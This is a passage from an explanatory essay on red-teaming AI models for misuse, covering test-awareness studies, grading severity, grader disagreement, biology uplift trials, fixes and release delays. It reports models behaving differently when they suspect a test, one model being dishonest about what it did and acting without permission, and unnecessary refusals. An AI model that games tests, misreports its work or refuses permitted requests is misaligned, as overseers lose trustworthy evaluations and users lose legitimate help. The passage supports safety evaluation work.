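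A test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

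Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in tests of agent safety than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

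Both studies looked at how agents behave when acting on their own, so applying their findings to misuse testing is a guess. A model that suspects a test might refuse to write a letter it would write for a real scammer, or it might think the widow isn't real and write a letter it would otherwise refuse. A lab could check for this by repeating a successful approach with and without a statement that the request is a test of fraud safeguards. If the statement makes the model more willing to help, the lab has found another weakness, because a scammer can type the same statement.

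## Judging how serious a finding is

The tester who played the romance scammer hands in 28 conversations and counts three of them as successes. Somebody at the lab now has to decide whether this is a reason to delay the release, a job for next month or nothing much. The count alone doesn't help, since it would be the same if the model had written three rude limericks. The lab needs separate answers to four questions:

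1. Did the model break its policy?
2. Is the output correct, or at least good enough to work?
3. Would it help this attacker do something he couldn't otherwise do, or do it more cheaply?
4. How much harm could follow?

The answers often point in different directions, as in these invented findings.

| Finding | Broke policy? | Correct? | Helps this attacker? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
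| A rude limerick for a bored teenager | Yes | Nothing to get wrong | No, he could have written it | Embarrassment |
| A love letter asking a widow for money, for a scammer | Yes | Convincing | Yes, it saves him hours of clumsy writing | About $2,000 per victim |
| Confident but wrong instructions for a poison, for a novice | Yes | No | No, though a chemist might repair the mistake | None from him, possibly deaths from the chemist |
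| An accurate account of a bank's unpublished fraud checks, for a scammer | No | Yes | Yes | Several people's savings |

A team that counted only policy violations would give the limerick and the love letter examples the same rank and miss the bank example. The poison example shows why a finding needs to include an attacker profile.

When a model can act, the lab also has to grade what it did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a seven-level scale for agents' actions. The grade depends on whether the action was reversible, reached another party and gave the agent more powers. The researchers applied the scale to four models and two defences in simulated office tasks. Attackers had a success rate of zero against one defence, but it still let an agent leak information to another party through a tool it didn't filter.

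### Scoring the request and the answer

Scale AI, which red-teams models for labs, businesses and public bodies, scores cyber misuse in two parts. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), graders score the user's request first, before they read the answer, so that a harmless answer doesn't make the request look innocent or a dangerous one make it look malicious.

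Graders then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what he would still have to do himself. Working code scores higher than an explanation because the user only has to choose a target, not write the code as well. Graders combine the two scores to rate the finding critical, high or medium. A working program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user wanted to check his own code, and a critical one if he named a target.

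A careful criminal wouldn't name a target, though, and the program would work just as well for him. Scale tells graders to ignore cover stories and to score a conversation as a whole, so that three harmless-looking pieces that together make a tool are graded as that tool. That helps, but a conversation in which the criminal leaves out his purpose still gets the lower grade. The scale therefore measures the model's judgement better than it measures the harm that might follow.

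Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Most people who ask a model about security are developers, students and defenders, and an attacker who is refused can try a more permissive model. Scale's testers write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models, and it published the results in November. Another model graded the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

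The gap is too wide to be a quirk of the grading, but the percentages need careful interpretation. An answer can be specific enough to act on and still not work. Each prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having experts judge what the agents build. A violation rate also doesn't measure excessive caution, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when customers worry about their models. It would be good for someone without that interest to repeat the test.

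### When graders disagree

A red-teaming result can change with the grader's definition of success, even when the model's answers stay the same. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

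The researchers then gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had produced under an automated attack. Wan also read all the answers and counted 48 successes. Depending on the grader and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

Plain agreement is a poor way to compare graders here, because the attack nearly always failed. A grader that answered "no" every time would agree with Wan on 95% of the answers. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

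κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best automated grader, a model given written criteria and a yes-or-no choice, scored 0.81 against Wan's labels. OpenAI's moderation filter scored 0.21. It agreed with Wan on 92% of the answers, less often than the grader that always marks no.

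Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as OpenAI's filter flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of harm. The same filter has no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody.

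The success rate also depended on the cutoff. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

A lab comparing two models could reach opposite conclusions depending on which grader it used. One widely used grader put the attack's success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's filter put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. Wan's own labels showed no clear difference. The graders agreed about large effects, and all eight rated a second attack, which altered the model itself, as far more successful than the first. All eight also gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers Wan had labeled as successful attacks, so a lab with too few people to read everything should have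 them read the answers on which its graders disagree.

Wan's labels may also be wrong. Only one person made them, so we can't tell from the study how closely two people would agree. A programmer can tell whether a piece of code would run, but may accept an invented claim about a country they know little about.

Better instructions can prevent some grading errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a grading model that identifies the harmful content in an answer before comparing it with the request. This should stop it from marking a refusal as harmful because the subject was sensitive, or an answer as safe because it opened with a disclaimer. Scale's graders start with the request instead. Either order can work, as long as the grader finishes the first judgement before starting the second.

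Labs need experts to judge findings in specialised subjects, and experts disagree too. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate its help with biological and chemical weapons from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 meant specific help that saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The experts rated the feasibility of the resulting plan separately, from 0 to 3, so they could call the model helpful without calling the plan workable.

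Several experts said the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about. One of them warned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field. If so, a novice's feeling that the model helped is poor evidence that its answer was right, and somebody who knows the subject has to check it.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

The earlier calculation for a patient attacker works for any low success rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

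1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 200 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

There may also be a serious weakness even if every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, a tester's 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so 300 failures in a row put the upper 95% bound on the rate at about 1%. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. With only 300, the tester can't rule out a weakness that someone making 200 attempts would find 87% of the time.

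Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, which they often aren't. Suppose a model fails on 9 of 1,849 prompts, or about 0.5%. Each prompt might work about once in 200 tries, as the calculations assume, or nine prompts might work every time and the rest never. In the second case, a criminal who found one of the nine on a forum would need only one attempt, while a criminal whose goal none of the nine served would fail however many times he repeated his prompt. A lab can tell the two cases apart by running every prompt several times.

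Attackers also learn, so their later attempts are better. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its scores are probably optimistic because it used each prompt once and no attacker adapted to the answers. A ban lowers an attacker's chance of success by ending the attempts early. Testing one false pretext 300 times reveals little about the next pretext, so the bound covers only the kind of attack that the tester tried.

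An attacker can exploit a lucky answer only if he recognises it. On one set of difficult biology questions, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 if graders took the best of 30 answers to each question. The company treated the average as the fairer measure because an attacker couldn't have picked out the correct answers. A romance scammer can read 30 letters and send the best one, so the best of 30 is the right measure for him.

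### Playing the attacker with and without the model

A correct answer to a harmful request may still add nothing to what a search engine offers. Researchers test this with an uplift trial. They give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and have graders score the results without knowing who had access. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, or their ratio. Most published trials concern biology.

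RAND ran an early test of whether language models help people plan biological attacks, using models from the summer of 2023 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan of attack.

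Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored separately at first. Then the lowest and highest scorers explained their scores and everyone scored again, which lowered the average by more than half a point. Because an attack has to be both biologically and operationally feasible, the final score was the geometric mean of the two. A plan with a 9 for one and a 1 for the other got a 3, where an ordinary average would have given it a 5.

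Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and those written without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to carry out. Scores for the four teams with only internet access ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so the scenario and the people on the team seem to have mattered more than the model. An additional team of skilled jailbreakers scored highest, at 5.24, but credited its reading of published research rather than the model. That team also skipped the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

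In OpenAI's trial, published in early 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises the result as at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant. The gain on a ten-point scale was 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

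Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials should be treated less as conclusions than as opportunities to design better research. This was sound advice, because twelve teams could have revealed only a very large effect. RAND had also tested its two models with their safeguards on, and one refused so many questions that its users went back to Google.

In Anthropic's 2025 trials, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others also with Claude, its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer mistakes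 that would have caused the plan to fail.

Anthropic had already delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days after a trial. With Claude Opus 4, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education, so it added stronger protections as a precaution. It didn't claim that anyone could have carried out the plans.

### Novices in a laboratory

Writing a plan is easier than following one. A 2024 Anthropic pilot found no uplift in basic laboratory work, but it had only eight participants, and those without a model did surprisingly well.

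*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that stood in for a longer and more dangerous procedure, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

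Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift, but it is only weak evidence against it because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

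Partial results were more favourable to the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly on any one, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It put the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. A tenfold uplift from those models is therefore very unlikely, but they may have helped a little, a lot or not at all.

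Laboratory work may depend on skills nobody can learn from text, which would help explain why the models didn't help more and why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models had also often given wrong advice, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Many people who seemed to have failed for lack of manual skill had made a mistake earlier, in a step they could have done entirely on a computer. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the earlier models' mistakes. If the bad advice was a large part of the problem, the same trial today might well find more uplift.

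The effect was already large for tasks done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for problems in eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts' scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The models alone often did better still, so adding a novice often lowered the score. Only 57 people took part, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tasks. Some of the researchers worked at Scale AI.

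### Why the trials differ

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models from | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Written plan | 2023 | Internet | No clear difference |
| OpenAI | 100 biologists and students | Written answers | 2023 | Internet | Small gain, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan | 2025 | Internet | Much better plans |
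| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 2025 | Internet | No clear difference in completion |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 2025 | Internet | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | Written protocol | 2026 | Internet and an older model | Fewer critical failures |

The models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but that can't fully explain the differences, because two trials with similar models from 2025 gave such different results. The task matters at least as much. A model can write most of an answer by itself, but in a laboratory a person has to understand the advice, catch its mistakes and do the work by hand.

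A novice has more to learn from a model, but an expert asks better questions and catches more of its mistakes, so either could gain more from using it. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, though neither gain was clear enough to rely on. A lab that worries about novices should consider which effect is larger before treating a trial with PhDs as a worst case or a best case.

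The 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much time and luck can affect results. Biologists with no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, ten people using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse than its predecessor. Its users had to fit their 16 hours into three days rather than four, and in a group of ten, two or three weak participants can change the average. Anthropic had said that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and all three averages were well above that. Even the best protocol contained two mistakes that would each have ruined the procedure.

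What a trial shows can depend on its comparison group. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan more than Kimi K3 did. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge the added risk of a release, and OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. But the report also concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can't establish that, because both might help much more than a search engine. The trial found an inconclusive difference between two small groups, which doesn't support the conclusion, though the quality of the plans might.

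An internet-only group is also becoming less realistic. The researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines to create one, and few real attackers will do the same. The comparison still measures how much language models as a whole have added, but not how much one more model adds.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, argues that in-depth studies often take too long to fit into commercial release cycles. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February, when the models it tested were no longer the best available. A lab that has to decide within weeks will usually have either a quick trial of the model in question or a careful trial of an older one.

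### From uplift to harm

Even a precise estimate of uplift doesn't show how much more harm to expect. Somebody who becomes five times as likely to complete a laboratory task still needs materials, money, a way to avoid the police and a reason to hurt people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the novice trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with human-caused outbreaks becoming twice as likely. This is a guess, and forecasters had also expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the share who did. It is still reasonable to expect harm to increase by less than the uplift, but a doubled chance of such an outbreak would be among the most serious findings a red team could report.

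Fraud requires a different calculation, because many people already have the motive and the means. The hypothetical scammer in the attacker profile gained about $1,600 from the extra conversations a model let him hold. If 1,000 scammers did the same, their victims would lose another $1.6 million. A grader who considered only a single love letter sent to one widow might rate the finding as medium.

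## Turning findings into fixes and release decisions

After the graders rate the romance-scam finding, someone has to fix the weakness, and someone has to decide whether the model can be released before the fix is ready. These are usually different people, and a finding can fail to reach either of them.

### From report to retest

A colleague first tries to reproduce the attack from the tester's record, using the same model version and safeguards. The attack worked in two of the tester's eight repeats, so one refusal is weak evidence that it doesn't work. If the true success rate is 25%, eight attempts will all fail about 10% of the time, and the colleague needs 11 attempts to get that chance below 5%.

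The finding then needs one owner with a deadline. At Microsoft, the product teams make the repairs, not the red team, but that doesn't settle which team is responsible. One group may train the model's refusals, another may run the filters, and fraud investigators may handle the bans, so each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with the scammer.

After the repair, the tester should try her old route again to see whether it still works, and someone who has never seen it should try to reach the same goal, because they may find another route. Eleven failures in a row would now be good evidence that the repair changed something, but showing that the success rate had fallen to 1% or less would take about 300. The lab can then warn other developers whose models may share the weakness, and publish what is safe to publish.

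Sometimes the lab will decide to leave a weakness open. It should write down who accepted the risk and why, because otherwise someone reading the list of open findings can't tell whether the lab chose to leave a weakness unfixed or never got round to it.

### Choosing the repair

| Repair | Effect on the romance scammer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model stops helping him deceive people | Another pretext may still work |
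| Filters | A separate program blocks letters that ask for money | A filter that reads one letter can't tell a scammer from a husband |
| Monitoring | Investigators notice his pattern of use and ban him | He has already sent some letters, and he can open another account |
| Restricted access | Only verified customers can use the riskiest features | Honest people without the right papers lose them too |
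| Delay | Nobody gets the model yet | It repairs nothing by itself, and it is only possible before release |

Labs combine several kinds of safeguards. The plan in Anthropic's report on its stricter safeguards, for example, includes live filters, later review of conversations, access controls, a bug bounty and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The company also ran an uplift trial using a recently discovered jailbreak, which is a good way to learn how much a weakness matters before deciding how many resources to put into fixing it.

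A broad filter can block more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose people ask a model for 200,000 letters a month that mention both love and money, and 1,000 of the requests come from scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly blocks 2% of the honest letters would stop 900 scam letters and 3,980 honest ones. The lab could avoid this by blocking only the sequence of requests that the tester used. That patch would pass a retest of her exact conversation but miss a scammer who asked for a plane ticket instead of cash.

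The attacker profile suggests that monitoring across conversations would be a better fix. The scammer carries on about 60 conversations, while a husband who wants help with a letter about the rent is writing only to his wife, so monitoring can tell them apart even if their letters are identical.

In 2026 the White House shut down Anthropic's release of its Fable model in a dispute over a narrow patch, according to The Next Web. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #173* that the administration would let Fable return once Anthropic had fixed a particular jailbreak. He calls this impossible because writing secure code takes the same skill as finding holes in it. He thinks Anthropic could only stop trying to block requests to find holes or make Fable worse at coding in general.

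He is right that no filter can distinguish between identical requests made with different motives. But labs have options between the two he describes. Fable 5's filters pass suspicious requests to a weaker model, so an honest programmer gets a worse answer instead of none. A lab can also give verified defenders wider access. These options still inconvenience honest users, though less than losing the model's coding skill altogether would. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

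### Turning prompts into repeatable tests

Later training can undo a fix without anyone noticing, so labs save the prompts that drew out harmful responses and rerun them on each new version. A single saved conversation is a poor test because the model may learn to refuse only that conversation. To test a fix for romance scams, a lab might write 30 scam requests with different pretexts and 30 requests for honest love letters that mention money. The model fails if it helps with the first set or refuses the second.

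OpenAI was building tests of this sort by 2023. Its system card for GPT-4 describes prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with crimes, with classifiers and people judging the answers. The company reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Later that year, OpenAI compared an early version of DALL-E 3 with the launch version on problems such as unrequested sexual images and pictures of public figures. Such comparisons show whether a known problem shrank.

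Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, describes a test that also counts unnecessary refusals. For each prompt, Claude writes an answer, and a different model that tries to be as helpful as possible writes several reference answers. One classifier marks refusals and another marks answers that break Anthropic's policies. Claude's refusal counts as unnecessary if at least one reference answer helped without breaking a policy. Anthropic gives the example of a model refusing to discuss which buildings in the video game Minecraft would cause the most casualties if destroyed.

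Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor on prompts that Anthropic had kept out of training, or 31% fewer when it reasoned at length first. Anthropic says policy violations stayed low. However, the method depends on the reference model, because a needless refusal counts as justified if that model can't produce a safe way to help.

Experts' knowledge can become a repeatable test too. Anthropic had specialists write 33 questions about biological weapons, and compared the model's answers with those of novices, people with a relevant degree and people with a relevant doctorate. It ran its tests on six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development and gave decision-makers the highest score that any version achieved. This was cautious, because an earlier version might have been more dangerous than the final one. The trials with human participants were too slow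 to repeat on every version. Anthropic didn't rerun them on the final version, but checked that its automated test scores were in the same range as those of the version used in the trials.

### The ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team received results from a controlled trial suggesting that a version of Claude close to release could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to the news site Hvylya's summary of a TIME investigation, they went through the data for hours but still didn't know whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held the release for ten days.

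Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that senior members of the safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei in a Slack message in mid-February, when the model was days from release and competitors were hurrying to release their own.

Anthropic's system card gives the scores from two uplift trials, in which people had 12 hours to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude.

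| Participants | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outsiders, from the company Sepal | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | 2.1 |

Before the trials, Anthropic had decided that an average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate a dangerous ability. It had also calculated that a fivefold uplift in a real-world trial would add significant risk, and that up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. The results were below all of these limits, but one employee using Claude scored 91%. In a separate test of a long virology task, the model scored 69.7%, where Anthropic would have ruled out the danger below 50% and assumed it above 80%.

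A night with the data didn't settle the matter. If ±21 is the uncertainty in the outsiders' average, the true figure could have been 71%, almost three times the score without Claude and over the limit of 2.8 times. If it is only the spread between participants, the average was more reliable than that. But even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Normally the Frontier Red Team writes a report, a second group, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide which safeguards the model needs. This time Anthropic added several more rounds between the two groups because the first results "revealed complex patterns". It concluded that its ordinary safeguards were enough and released the model with them. It also sped up work on filters and warned that the next model might well need stricter protection.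 Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Claude Opus 4 launched in May under those stricter safeguards.

So the ten days mostly gave people time to think. That was still useful, because a company that released first and finished its analysis afterwards would have had no good way to reverse the release if the analysis had turned out differently. The case also shows that an alarming result could reach the chief executive days before a launch and delay it. But Anthropic's account of the decision doesn't mention the ten-day hold, and the vivid details seem to come from the people who were in the hotel room.

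### Other releases that changed

Published cases are rare, and several concern the model's own conduct rather than misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

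Anthropic's latest delay concerned misuse. In a 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for them. He didn't name the models or give the classifiers' scores in the passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

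Even reporters found the essay hard to follow. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a release, while Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports a six-week delay to the start of training for the next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay to training. Delaying a release keeps a finished model away from criminals, while delaying training postpones the creation of the model itself.

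Outsiders usually learn that a company delayed a release or overruled a warning only if the company announces it or somebody talks to a journalist. Amodei conceded part of this in an earlier essay, writing of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reasonably takes this as an admission that a report can run to hundreds of pages and still be incomplete. The number of known delays therefore depends more on which companies like to discuss them than on how often red teams change a release.

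### Seventeen interviews in China

A less flattering view has to come from red teamers who can speak anonymously. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on anonymous interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. They included internal testers, engineers who did red teaming on the side, contractors, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert. The researchers recruited them through professional and social networks and by asking the first participants to suggest others. They tested their questions in two interviews, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Two researchers labelled the themes in the transcripts and settled disagreements by discussion.

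The participants' average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had done the work for less than a year.

Eleven people said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes happened just before the public release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a missed release date, so the people who receive the report have strong reasons not to want one. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

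In the worst case, a contractor's team made weather-prediction software invent weather disasters, with some entertaining touches, and the leaders liked the results enough to consider promoting them on social media. The team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the system. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said, though the blue team had no way to repair the flaw. These leaders seem to have been the client's, which is worse in one respect, because the people who had bought the test could also end it.

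Other organisations aimed only to satisfy the regulator. One tester received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided a keyword list between them and discussed little else. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

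Red and blue roles often overlapped, with some people both attacking the system and proposing repairs. This can speed up a repair, but one researcher thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model became less creative and tried attacks the developers had already prepared for. A manager told another tester to use his imagination and avoid attacks already described online, since the engineers would have fixed those, but nobody seems to have checked whether they had. A set of repeatable tests would have covered the old attacks and left him free to look for new ones.

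Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One exception was a tester who used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of misinformation into many versions. His team adopted the method and began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

The red teams also had little standing. In one government project, six junior testers worked opposite 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Few teams studied the people they were meant to protect, and when the researchers asked who those people were, the teams gave vague answers.

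The study can't show how common any of this is. Its 17 participants were recruited partly through one another, so they may share employers, friends or grievances, and the study didn't include accounts from their bosses or clients. Five were university researchers. The products included a make-up app and an online shop, and nobody described testing a frontier model before release. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation.

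But companies outside China also face pressure to launch. Anthropic's testers raised their alarm about Claude 3.7 Sonnet days before release, when the interviewees said findings were least welcome, and the company held the model back. Anthropic may have a better culture, or biological weapons may be harder to dismiss than a faulty weather forecast. The evidence is also biased in opposite directions, because companies publicise the warnings they heeded, while anonymous employees are more likely to remember the ones their bosses ignored. I expect the organisational problems to appear elsewhere too, at least for findings less frightening than a pandemic.

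### What gives a red team authority

A red team has authority if its findings can delay a launch. The weather-software testers had skill and access but no authority, because the client could stop the work when it became embarrassing.

Who the testers report to matters first, because a manager responsible for the launch has to choose between a tester's report and his own deadline. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is instead in the policy organisation, and its reports go to the chief executive along with another group's criticism, so nobody below him can quietly suppress them. The team still isn't independent of the company, since the chief executive also wants to sell the model.

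The red team's budget should also be separate from the product team's, and the lab should set it before anyone knows the results. If a product team pays for its own testing, it can run out of money partway through.

The power to delay a release is harder to design. A red team with a permanent veto would face pressure from every executive with a deadline, and the company might start hiring testers who seldom use it. A short automatic hold would probably work better. For example, a finding above an agreed severity could stop the release for ten days unless an executive signed a written reason for going ahead sooner. The hold would allow enough time to repeat a trial's analysis, and the signature would show who had taken the risk.

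Testers also need protection when they bring bad news. A lab can keep the original report where the product team can't edit it, let testers appeal to the board, and keep their pay independent of whether the blue team wins. Paying testers per finding would also be a mistake, because it would reward finding 40 minor problems, such as rude poems, over one serious problem, such as a convincing scam.

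A red team is harder to silence when its job includes speaking publicly about its findings. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic's team as unique among AI companies in having a mandate both to evaluate models and to publicise its findings widely. But a company benefits much more from findings that make its models look powerful and its staff look careful than from a finding that its filter missed an obvious scam, so a mandate to publish helps most if it also covers embarrassing failures.

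### Independence or closeness

Testers who work closely with a product team from early on can find weaknesses while they are still easy to fix. They know which safeguards are new and whom to ask about them, and engineers are more likely to believe a colleague who has helped them before. Ren, Cheon and Li recommend testing throughout development partly for these reasons, and think it would make red teamers seem less disruptive.

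Testers who work closely with engineers may come to share their assumptions and soften reports that criticise them. An independent team avoids much of this, but it may arrive late, misunderstand the system and report problems that nobody feels obliged to fix.

A lab can get most of the benefits of both close collaboration and independence by splitting the work between two groups. The first can work beside the engineers during development and help design the fixes. The second, which had no part in the fixes, can then run the final tests, rate the remaining problems and report directly to whoever decides on the release. A small lab that can't afford two groups could hire outsiders for the last stage, provided that the product team doesn't choose or pay them.

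Anthropic is now trying a version of this with outside organisations. Johnson reports that it has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include such embedded evaluators. They could confirm, as other outsiders can't, that a delay happened for the stated reason or that a warning went unheeded. That depends on whether they may publish a disagreement without Anthropic's permission, and whether the company would invite them back if they did.

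## Comparing red-team results with real misuse

After a release, the lab can compare what real malicious users do with the model to what its testers predicted. Each kind of misuse then has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What testers found | What malicious users did | In the romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and prevented | The weakness | Tried and failed, or gave up | The scammer gets refusals for ten hours and leaves |
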